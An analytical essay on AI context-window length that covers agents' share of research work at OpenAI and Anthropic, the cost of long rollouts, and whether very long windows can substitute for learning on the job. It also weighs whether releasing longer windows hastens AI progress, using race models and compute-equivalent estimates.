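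A developer may also train models with longer windows than it offers customers, since Claude 3 could accept far more tokens than Anthropic made available. No agent could debug a complex system within GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, so earlier growth in windows may have been necessary for the later growth in the length of tasks agents can complete. But by 2024, the windows on sale were no longer the main constraint on agents' performance on METR's tasks.

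### What agents do inside OpenAI

Longer windows could speed up AI research more directly through agents that do some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report in a series of the same name, estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

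OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of window length. The success rate doubled while the window of its flagship models stayed the same, but its researchers may have used internal models with different limits. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that the researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If so, the models improved by more or less than the figures suggest.

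OpenAI's researchers get much of their extra work done by running several agents at once. By October, their agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and by the middle of that month more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at the same time. Each agent has its own window, so four agents with million-token windows can work with four million tokens in total.

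People still do most of the planning. The September report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training developed ideas with Codex.

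Models' capabilities don't necessarily improve as fast as agents' activity grows. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI's version of the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, but the difference between these rates is tiny compared with the growth in agents' working hours.

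There is stronger evidence that AI has sped up model development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores on a similar index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead think higher spending explains much of it. The acceleration began four months before Anthropic first sold an Opus model with a million-token window, so that launch can't have started it.

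A longer window may help more in real research than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, because an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

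Some of the rest may reflect missing background, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design. A longer window could help if someone had written this down, and a model that learned it on the job would be doing a form of continual learning. But real tasks also have vague instructions and faulty tools, which more context would not fix. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for these problems, and the adjustment is itself uncertain.

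### Slower experiments

Longer rollouts also slow research down. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the *Latent Space* podcast that as models think for longer, "you get bottlenecked by wall-clock time". Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one before they can design the next. Repeating an experiment is much harder when a model takes three hours to answer than when it answers instantly. In remarks that Epoch AI quotes, Brown called this perhaps the strongest argument that AI progress will take a long time.

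Khatri and colleagues describe a training run that updated a small model 7,400 times. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a 12,288-token rollout takes about two minutes and a million-token rollout takes 2.8 hours. Waiting for a new rollout before every update would take 10.5 days in total with the short rollouts and 2.3 years with the long ones.

Khatri and colleagues avoid much of this waiting by letting the model continue a rollout while its weights change. They found that training worked best when it could run up to eight updates ahead of the rollouts. This cuts the minimum wait to a little over a day for the short rollouts and about three and a half months for the long ones. Real agent runs differ from this calculation because much of their text comes from tools, and a model can read text faster than it writes it, but the agent may also have to wait for the tools. A run with longer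 rollouts might also need fewer updates.

Better forecasts can shorten experiments too. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results at 100,000. A researcher who trusts such a curve can stop a weak experiment halfway. But Khatri and colleagues also warn that a method that looks better in a small run may be worse in a large one, so short tests can't always replace long ones.

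Long rollouts also take computing power away from other experiments. OpenAI already describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. By the formula for Kimi K2.6, and allowing for the context growing during the rollout, a million-token rollout takes about 1,100 times as much arithmetic as one of 12,288 tokens. It has 81 times as many tokens, and because of attention each token takes about 14 times as much arithmetic on average. If attention took no more arithmetic per token in a long context than in a short one, a developer would give up about 80 short rollouts for each long one instead of 1,100.

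## Could very long windows take the place of learning on the job?

Reinforcement learning improves a model before its release. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model loses whatever it worked out in one session unless someone saves it. A new employee, by contrast, learns on the job, and may contribute little for six months and then become hard to replace. Researchers call a model's ability to keep learning after deployment continual learning. The strongest claim for long windows is that they could provide it, because a model with months of work in its window would learn from that record as an employee learns from experience, with no change to its weights.

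### Amodei's claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this idea. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he said that developers could already build windows of 100 million words, "roughly what a human hears in their lifetime", if they could serve them. That comparison overstates the size of such a window, because 100 million words over 80 years is about 3,400 words a day, or less than half an hour of speech. He also said that long windows would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by a lack of continual learning.

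In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei went into more detail, describing in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He said a million tokens "can be days of human learning", since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. He thought in-context learning and the broad knowledge from training might together be enough for AI that matches the best human experts, but he said he didn't know for sure. Patel left out that doubt when he later presented the view to Reiner Pope as "in-context learning is enough".

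Amodei's best example is programming. An engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its window and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code stores much of what the staff have learned, and few other jobs leave such a record. Epoch AI also sees long windows as a route to continual learning, but it partly agrees with Patel. It says companies would have to digitize far more of their work, including all recent interactions between staff, before a model could learn from it.

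### How many tokens is a month of work?

Estimates of the context length required differ by a factor of almost 500. The table converts them to eight-hour working days and 21-day working months.

| Estimate | Tokens per working day | Tokens per working month | Work that fits in a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only (forum comment) | 30,000 | 630,000 | 33 days |
| Text and spoken thought (Epoch AI) | 100,000 | 2.1 million | 10 days |
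| 100 million tokens for six months (Patel) | 790,000 | 17 million | 10 hours |
| 100 million tokens for one month (Dwarkesh Patel) | 4.8 million | 100 million | 1.7 hours |
| Screen recording (Epoch AI) | 14.4 million | 302 million | 33 minutes |

The lowest estimate, 15 million tokens, comes from a commenter on an online forum, who multiplied 30,000 tokens a day by 500 days. Epoch AI also allows 30,000 tokens a day for reading, about three research papers, but adds 60,000 for the worker's thoughts. This assumes six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which comes to 45,000 words. Epoch AI rounds the total to 100,000 tokens a day and arrives at about 35 million for a 360-day working year. A year of 250 working days would come to 25 million.

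Screen recording takes far more tokens. At 250 tokens an image and two images a second, a million tokens last 2,000 seconds. Epoch AI calculates that 10 million tokens would hold about six hours of continuous recording and 10 billion would hold eight months. Counted in eight-hour days, 10 billion tokens would hold almost three years of work. Most of those images would be nearly identical. One image a second, at the 70 tokens Google uses for some models, would need only 2 million tokens per eight-hour day.

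Patel has not explained his figure of 100 million tokens, and he has used it for both one month and six months. The figure is plausible if the record comes from an AI agent instead of a person. An agent that completes ten coding sessions of 300,000 tokens a day produces 63 million a month, though much of that would be tool output that nobody needs to keep. The text estimates are therefore closer to the length of a well-edited record, while Patel's figure is closer to an agent's unedited output.

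### What a year in the window would cost

Amodei called longer windows "an engineering and inference problem", and Pope thinks memory bandwidth will keep very long ones too expensive unless sparse attention helps. Whether they could replace learning on the job depends on which estimate of the size of work experience is right. A year of text and thought, or 25 million tokens, would take up 878 GB in the cache of Kimi K2.6, at 35,136 bytes a token. One GB200 rack could hold 14 such caches, one for each AI worker, alongside the model's weights. At Pope's rental price of $144 an hour for the rack, each worker would cost about $10 an hour, less than most office staff.

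A month of work at Patel's figure of 100 million tokens would raise the cost to $48 an hour, because only three caches fit. A month of screen recording would need nearly the whole rack. Even text would be far more expensive at current prices, since rereading 25 million tokens at Fable 5.2's rate for cached input would cost $5 per step. Still, the hardware doesn't rule out a year of text, though it's less certain whether a model could learn much from it.

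### What a written record leaves out

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, such as ones that tidy transcripts or pick clips to share. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still hired people, because people notice small things and get better.

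He compared the models' situation to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying for the first time. However good the notes become, no student will play well from reading them. Something similar happened when Patel programmed with Claude Code. After summarizing a session, it would sometimes undo an improvement that had been hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

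These examples are stronger evidence against notes than against long windows. A window that keeps the whole record is closer to one student who remembers every attempt. Patel found that when he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then improved once it had seen how he rewrote them. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style, which a longer window would have kept.

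Some knowledge is hard to put into words, but Epoch AI points out that tokens can represent sound and images as well as text. It adds that a model could use its idle time to connect new information with what it already has. Epoch AI also suggests that developers could train the KV cache directly, so that it holds whatever is most useful for later work instead of keys and values computed from a text. The window's contents would then no longer correspond to anything a person could read.

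Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a task that a long window might handle. A biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to solve it. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that no one will build a training program for every small task. But at 250 tokens an image, a million-token window holds 4,000 labeled examples from the biologist's own laboratory. Detailed slides would need more tokens each, so fewer would fit.

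### Learning from months of examples

The biologist's examples are useful only if the model learns from them. The evidence for long windows is weakest here, since most leading models in LEAPS learned patterns no better from longer inputs. Months of work would consist largely of such patterns, for example which clients object to which terms. Epoch AI adds that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes go badly wrong long before their windows are full. Users also find that a model in a long conversation can give its earlier mistakes too much weight, so they start a new chat.

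Amodei attributes such failures to training. In Patel's interview, he said that quality may fall if a developer trains a model at a much shorter context length than the one at which it serves the model. If he is right, training on longer inputs would fix the problem. Patel asked whether that would leave room for fewer training examples on the same chips, but moved on before Amodei answered. Patel returned to Amodei's remark in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, arguing that if skills learned on short tasks don't carry over even to longer ones, they are unlikely to carry over to building a business from scratch.

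The forum commenter who estimated 15 million tokens argued instead that a model doesn't need to recall every word of its record, only to do as well as someone who read a book a year ago and kept the skills. He expected the first public signs of failure in 2026 if usable length didn't improve. It has since improved, but mostly for recall, which he considered less important.

There may also be a limit that training on long inputs can't remove. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model uses its context as evidence for choosing among ideas it can already represent. If the right idea isn't among them, more evidence won't help, "regardless of context size". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise suggests that in-context learning recombines existing concepts, while changes to the weights could create new ones. This is a serious objection to using windows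 for original research, but it matters less for most jobs, where a new employee mainly learns facts, preferences and procedures of familiar kinds.

### Is continual learning a bottleneck at all?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argued that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He thinks researchers will solve it eventually, but that the result will be a new type of AI rather than a refinement of current language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him calling the problem an "algorithmic nerd snipe", an irresistible distraction for researchers. He expects larger systems with better access to context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought Patel's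 trouble with his podcast tools came largely from putting little effort into them compared with what was possible.

Lambert and Patel are partly answering different questions. Lambert is right that models have kept improving quickly with fixed weights, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. Patel doesn't dispute this. He wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. He thinks every job involves skills specific to one company, and that a model without them can do many tasks but can't replace the employee.

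His newer argument would apply even if windows were unlimited. Everything a model learns in one customer's window stays there, so its developer learns nothing from it, despite using 30% to 50% of its computing power to serve customers. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the most valuable information about a model's mistakes appears only in deployment. No window could hold the experience of millions of users, so learning from that experience requires changing the model's weights. A long window could at best replace what one employee learns at one company.

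Forecasts are divided in the same way. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In February 2026 Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. As of August, according to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, products still relied on collections of text files that software adds to the context when they seem relevant.

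### Notes that the model writes for itself

Those text files are the cheapest alternative to a very long window. After each task, the model writes short reminders, such as a customer's preferred language, that always stay in its window, and longer documents that it can open when needed. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reminders a day and reserves half of a million-token window for them, the space will fill up in 50 days. A newer model could then condense the reminders, so a company would not have to start again with each release.

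The hard part of writing notes is predicting which details a future session will lack and need. The model also has to recognize when a note doesn't apply, which current models often fail to do. Pathways AI describes Claude ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Developers can train both skills by having one session write notes and rewarding the model for how well later sessions do with them. Such training would favor notes over longer windows, because it teaches the model to work with less context.

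### Putting the experience into the weights

The most direct way for a model to learn on the job is to update its weights after each day's work, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Test-time training continues this process on the user's own material, such as a contract or a work log, as the model reads it. The updated weights then hold a compressed version of what the model has read.

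NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* describes a method of this kind called TTT-E2E. An inner loop updates the model's weights on the context, and an outer loop, which runs before release, chooses starting weights from which those updates will work well. As with linear attention, the time to process each token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A TTT-E2E model with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention at 128,000 tokens and 35 times as fast at 2 million. It also predicted text better at 128,000 tokens.

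The 35-fold figure measures only speed, and NVIDIA's accompanying prediction results stop at 128,000 tokens. Many developers already use methods that need less compute than full attention, so the speed advantage over their models would be smaller. Preparing the starting weights was also 3.4 times slower than normal training on short texts, and compression loses details. NVIDIA compares test-time training to the brain and retrieval to a notepad, and expects people to need both. That seems right for a job where an agent must develop good judgment and also remember an exact delivery date.

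Google's Hope goes further by letting different parts of the model change at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, the language from the grammar-book experiment. With ordinary in-context learning, a model lost much of its Manchu after it was given the Kalamang material. A version that updated at three different speeds kept nearly all of it. If larger models also lose earlier learning when they take in new material, a window holding a year of work would have a similar problem. But the test used a small model based on Llama 3. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes models "forget a little bit less".

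No method is best at everything. Researchers who compared eight methods on changing tasks found that rewriting the prompt worked quickly on each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts, though unreliable feedback easily caused it to go wrong. Methods that compress the context, including a form of test-time training, saved computation but did little to help models learn new tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines quick improvements to the prompt with slower changes to the model's weights. This combination needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and the model forgot less.

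Private weights can use chips inefficiently. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) notes that chips run a model such as DeepSeek-V3 efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests share its weights. One person with a personal copy might use the chips over a hundred times less efficiently, while a large company could generate enough requests from its own staff and agents. But a very long window can't be shared either. A full private copy of Kimi K2.6 takes 500 GB, as much memory as the cache for 14 million tokens. By Epoch AI's estimate of how much text and thought a job involves, that many tokens would cover about seven months of work. Beyond that point, the private weights would take less memory than the window.

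The two routes would also affect competition differently. Patel expects customers to become dependent on a model that has learned their business in its weights, since replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and hiring an intern. If that knowledge is kept as text instead, a customer who owns the text could move it to a rival's model with a similar window, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer learning in the weights.

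### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would take the records of a real job and test three versions of one model on new work from that job after a week, a month and six months. The first version would have the whole record in its window, the second would have only its own notes, and the third would have its weights updated on the same material. Each would have the same budget. If Amodei is right, the first version should keep improving as the record grows. If the version with notes does just as well, a window of a million tokens is probably long enough. If only the version with updated weights approaches what an employee achieves after six months, that would support Patel's view.

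A test based on programming would favor the window and the notes, because much of what a newcomer needs is already in files. Video editing would be a harder test, since Patel's editors learned his taste from months of reactions that nobody wrote down. The test should also include changes, such as a client reversing a decision in the fourth month. A model with the full record may find both decisions and follow the wrong one, while one with updated weights may keep following the old decision.

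The next step for test-time training is to try it on a model hundreds of times larger than NVIDIA's and measure exact recall and performance at work as well as text prediction. A developer could begin testing long windows with the 15 million tokens that the forum commenter proposed. Refiant AI's window would already hold about five months of text and thought by Epoch AI's estimate, so researchers could run the early stages of that test now.

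## Does releasing a longer window hasten AI progress as a whole?

A developer can train models with a long context window, and let its own researchers use them, without selling them to anyone. Anthropic had models that accepted a million tokens 17 months before its customers could send that many. The wider effects of releasing a long window are therefore separate from the effects of having one. Critics often say such releases are bad for "race dynamics", but Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, thought the phrase conflated several mechanisms. A longer window could earn money to buy chips, push rivals to release products sooner, prove that such a window is possible, or make researchers faster.

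### From one product to the whole field

If a longer window brings in revenue, the developer can spend it on computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world's total. The leading developers together probably still have less than half of that total, so they can keep taking chips from other uses. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast the industry adds computing power. Extra revenue would then mostly help one leading developer outbid another, which would do little to speed up the field as a whole.

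This could matter most in coding, since Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous moneymaker and the tool that is speeding up AI research. To confirm the revenue effect, a developer would need sales records showing that customers spent more because of the longer window, and evidence that it ordered more chips than planned. Public evidence suggests the effect is small, since use of Claude Sonnet 4 did not visibly jump when its window grew fivefold.

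Confirming that a longer window put pressure on rivals would require evidence that a rival changed its plans, and even that might not show that research sped up. If internal messages showed that Anthropic released Claude 2.1 earlier because of GPT-4 Turbo, that would prove OpenAI's launch sped up a product, but research would have sped up only if Anthropic had also started its next model sooner.

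A release, or perhaps even a private demonstration, can also remove doubt about whether something works. One commenter on an online forum gave a 30% chance to the unconfirmed theory that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, which was not yet on sale. For long windows, such proof probably added little by 2024, because the paper on ring attention, which splits one input across many chips, had come out four months before Google previewed its million-token window.

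Publishing a method helps rivals more than releasing a product does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given performance, so more developers can afford it. DeepSeek's published method for sparse attention helps its rivals in a similar way by lowering the cost of processing long inputs.

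Finally, a longer window could speed up the people and agents who do AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic calculates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and takes some part in over 90% of it. These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that AI changes which work a company does. Staff may run many experiments they would never have tried by hand, so the AI's share of the work can be large while progress is only slightly faster.

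METR measured speed more directly when it investigated Anthropic, and it attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But Anthropic removed many of the details before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether context length was one of them. A company could test whether a longer window speeds up its work by randomly assigning teams the same model with either 200,000 or a million tokens of context, then comparing how soon they finish similar projects.

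### What would have happened anyway

If one developer doesn't release a longer window, another probably will. A release is responsible only for what it adds in the meantime. Take an invented example, in which a feature arrives six months early and makes all AI research 2% faster:

time gained = head start × increase in research speed

= 182.5 days × 0.02 = 3.65 days

After six months, the feature would have existed anyway, so from then on research would go at the same speed with or without the early release. Later progress would still arrive about four days sooner.

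The next table varies both the head start and the increase in research speed. The three head starts are delays between the rival launches described earlier: the shortest, a typical early one and the longest. They are only stand-ins, because nobody knows when a rival would have acted if the first company had held back. The increases in research speed are invented.

| Increase in research speed | 15 days early | 6 months early | 22 months early |
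|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| 2% | 7 hours | 4 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 1.5 days | 18 days | 67 days |

A large improvement that nobody else would have made for years could speed up AI progress considerably. But a feature released six months before anyone else's would have to speed up all research by about 17% during those months to bring progress forward by one month.

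The table's figures also hold only if every researcher gets the feature at release. The developer's own staff may have had it for months, and then releasing it speeds up only other people's research. If those people do half of the field's work, the four-day gain falls to two days.

Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. After the head start ends, research follows the same path it would have followed anyway, but four days earlier. Every later milestone then arrives four days sooner, even if progress keeps accelerating because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. With accelerating progress, the difference in ability on a given date does grow, because each day brings more progress than the last.

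The gain can shrink if progress has to wait for something with a fixed date, such as the opening of a chip factory. It can grow if the early release leads to something that would not otherwise have happened, such as a large new investment.

### Anthropic's 100,000-token window

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) stated that the company generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

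Nine weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced a window eleven times as long as Claude's previous one. The announcement fits the policy on publication, since it lists uses for the window without explaining how Anthropic built it. It fits less well with the reason for deploying Claude. A smaller gap to the best public models is an argument for releasing a model that is no longer ahead, but Claude's window was now much longer than any OpenAI sold.

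Anthropic could answer that it never promised to stay behind. *Core views on AI safety* describes a trade-off in which safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology but also can't be limited to weak models. Some safety problems may appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and some methods work only on large models. These models are expensive, and customers who buy long windows help pay for them.

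A critic on an online forum disagreed, estimating in 2023 that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had caused two significant product features, including the 100,000-token window, and had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. The critic thought OpenAI would now need something very impressive in response, and that each new selling point would push every team to find another. Much of the estimate depended on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic.

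Another participant replied that a product arriving some months early is weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive equally early. Research would have continued even if the product had been released later. Investors may also respond mainly to how good the best model is, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same money whenever ChatGPT was released. A later release would also have delayed policymakers' attention. The critic answered that the effects compound, so transformative AI would arrive early by at least as many months as the product did. The other participant asked how that could be, if every event in the chain was going to happen anyway.

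The reply is stronger than the critic's case, at least for the 100,000-token window. OpenAI passed that length six months later, so the window would have had to make all AI research 50% faster during those months to bring progress forward by three months. The evidence on long windows shows no effect close to that size. The critic's case therefore depends on the window having attracted new money and attention, which are easier to attribute to ChatGPT.

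The argument came up again with later models. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that Dario Amodei gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was never a firm public commitment. Someone who asked Anthropic about such a policy reported that the company denied having one and considered Claude 3 noticeably better than any other model at its release.

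### What a model of the race adds

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the worry about racing mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

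Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by some margin. The second team can overtake by taking less precaution than the leader, by slightly more than that margin. It compares two values:

value of overtaking ≈ leader's precaution − lead

value of letting the leader win = leader's precaution × (1 − enmity)

Overtaking pays if the leader's precaution is greater than the lead divided by enmity, so the leader goes no higher than that:

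leader's precaution = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a precaution of 0.8, leaving a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, precaution falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In this model, a release makes the race safer if it extends the leader's advantage and more dangerous if it helps a follower catch up. A follower's longer window would therefore do harm if it brought the follower's overall ability much closer to the leader's, but a window that rivals soon match changes the lead very little.

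The model covers how carefully teams work, not when AI arrives, so it bears on the pace of progress only if precautions take time, as safety testing does. It also describes a single race with a single prize. Developers competing over context length can lose customers in one quarter and win them back in the next, so they have less reason to risk everything on one launch.

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejected the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like to slow down but feel forced to race. If some developers would go as fast as possible whatever their rivals did, then a rival's release or restraint can hardly change their pace. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which is itself in the race. It also doesn't rule out pressure on any developers that would rather be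 careful, and race models are most useful for those developers.

### Can holding back store up a sudden jump?

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. An AI safety researcher who had encouraged a project for evaluating models reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. He argued that people should share what they learn about the abilities and limits of models, especially of agents, even if this attracts investment. He reasoned that developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and that governments act mainly when they can see what AI can do. He roughly guessed that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

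Part of his argument was that improving agents early uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps only millions on the software that turns a model into an agent. If a small investment could make agents much better, the world was building up an "overhang" of untapped improvements that someone would eventually make all at once. He guessed that each day of acceleration through agents would later slow progress by half a day, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought that a day was worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because safety researchers would then have better systems to study.

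In the invented example, his central guess cuts the gain from 3.65 days to about 1.8, and his highest guess cuts it to less than half a day. But longer windows probably give back less time than agents do, because by his reasoning neglected areas give back the most, and several large companies were already working on longer windows in 2023. He was also defending sharing information, which is a weaker step than selling a product or publishing a method.

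Other researchers objected at the time to his claim that better agents would make AI safer. He expected agents to work through steps that people could read and check. The objectors expected developers to train agents on the results of complicated tasks, which would make their behavior harder to inspect. Reinforcement learning has since become central to model development, which supports their objection. The objection weakens the case for speeding up agents, but not for telling people what agents can do.

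Anthropic's delay in selling million-token windows partly tests the overhang idea. If the delay had built up a large gain, usage should have jumped visibly when the window was released in August 2025, but it did not. However, many models of that period used long inputs badly, so there may have been little usable gain to build up. Usage might jump more if a developer held back and then released a window that its models used well.

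The same researcher noticed that if each supposed cause of faster AI progress had as large an effect as its critics feared, the effects would add up to far more than all the progress there has been. Comparing the effect of a longer window with total progress helps to avoid that mistake.

### How large is one improvement within the total?

Researchers can compare very different improvements by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. In a 2023 paper on improving models without expensive retraining, Tom Davidson and colleagues called this the compute-equivalent gain:

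compute-equivalent gain = training compute the old version would need to match the new one ÷ training compute it actually used

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training and expresses each one's benefit as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model with a new prompting method does as well as one trained with five times the compute, the method has a gain of 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. They included tool use, better prompts and programs that organize a model's work, but a longer window was not one of the paper's categories.

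A single figure for the gain from a longer window would be hard to interpret, because the average depends entirely on the mix of tasks. The gain is 1, meaning no improvement, for a task that fits easily in the old window. It is infinite for a task that needs all its material in view and fits only in the new window, because no amount of extra training would let the old version catch up.

Gains can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% at a small scale but is four times as efficient in a training run 100,000 times as large. An experiment on a small model could therefore greatly understate how much a method would help a leading model.

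*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, provides a total for comparison. They combined results from many benchmarks into one scale of ability and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate:

equivalent time in years = ln(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ ln(6)

A 1.1-fold gain would equal 19 days of ordinary algorithmic progress, a 1.5-fold gain about 12 weeks, and a fivefold gain almost 11 months. These figures measure the size of an improvement, not how much sooner later AI arrives. If rivals match an improvement equal to 12 weeks of progress within six months, it brings later progress forward only by whatever it adds to research in those six months. The sixfold estimate covers all algorithmic improvements together, without separating out context length.

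Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, divided progress differently in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text after the first stage of training, with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

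| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 predicted text better. According to Kaplan, this is because large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, with hardly any difference in loss.

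Kaplan's comparison separates the effect of pretraining from that of later training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context length. However, both of those Claude models had 200,000-token windows, so their ten-point rise came without a longer advertised window. Longer rollouts in training may still have contributed.

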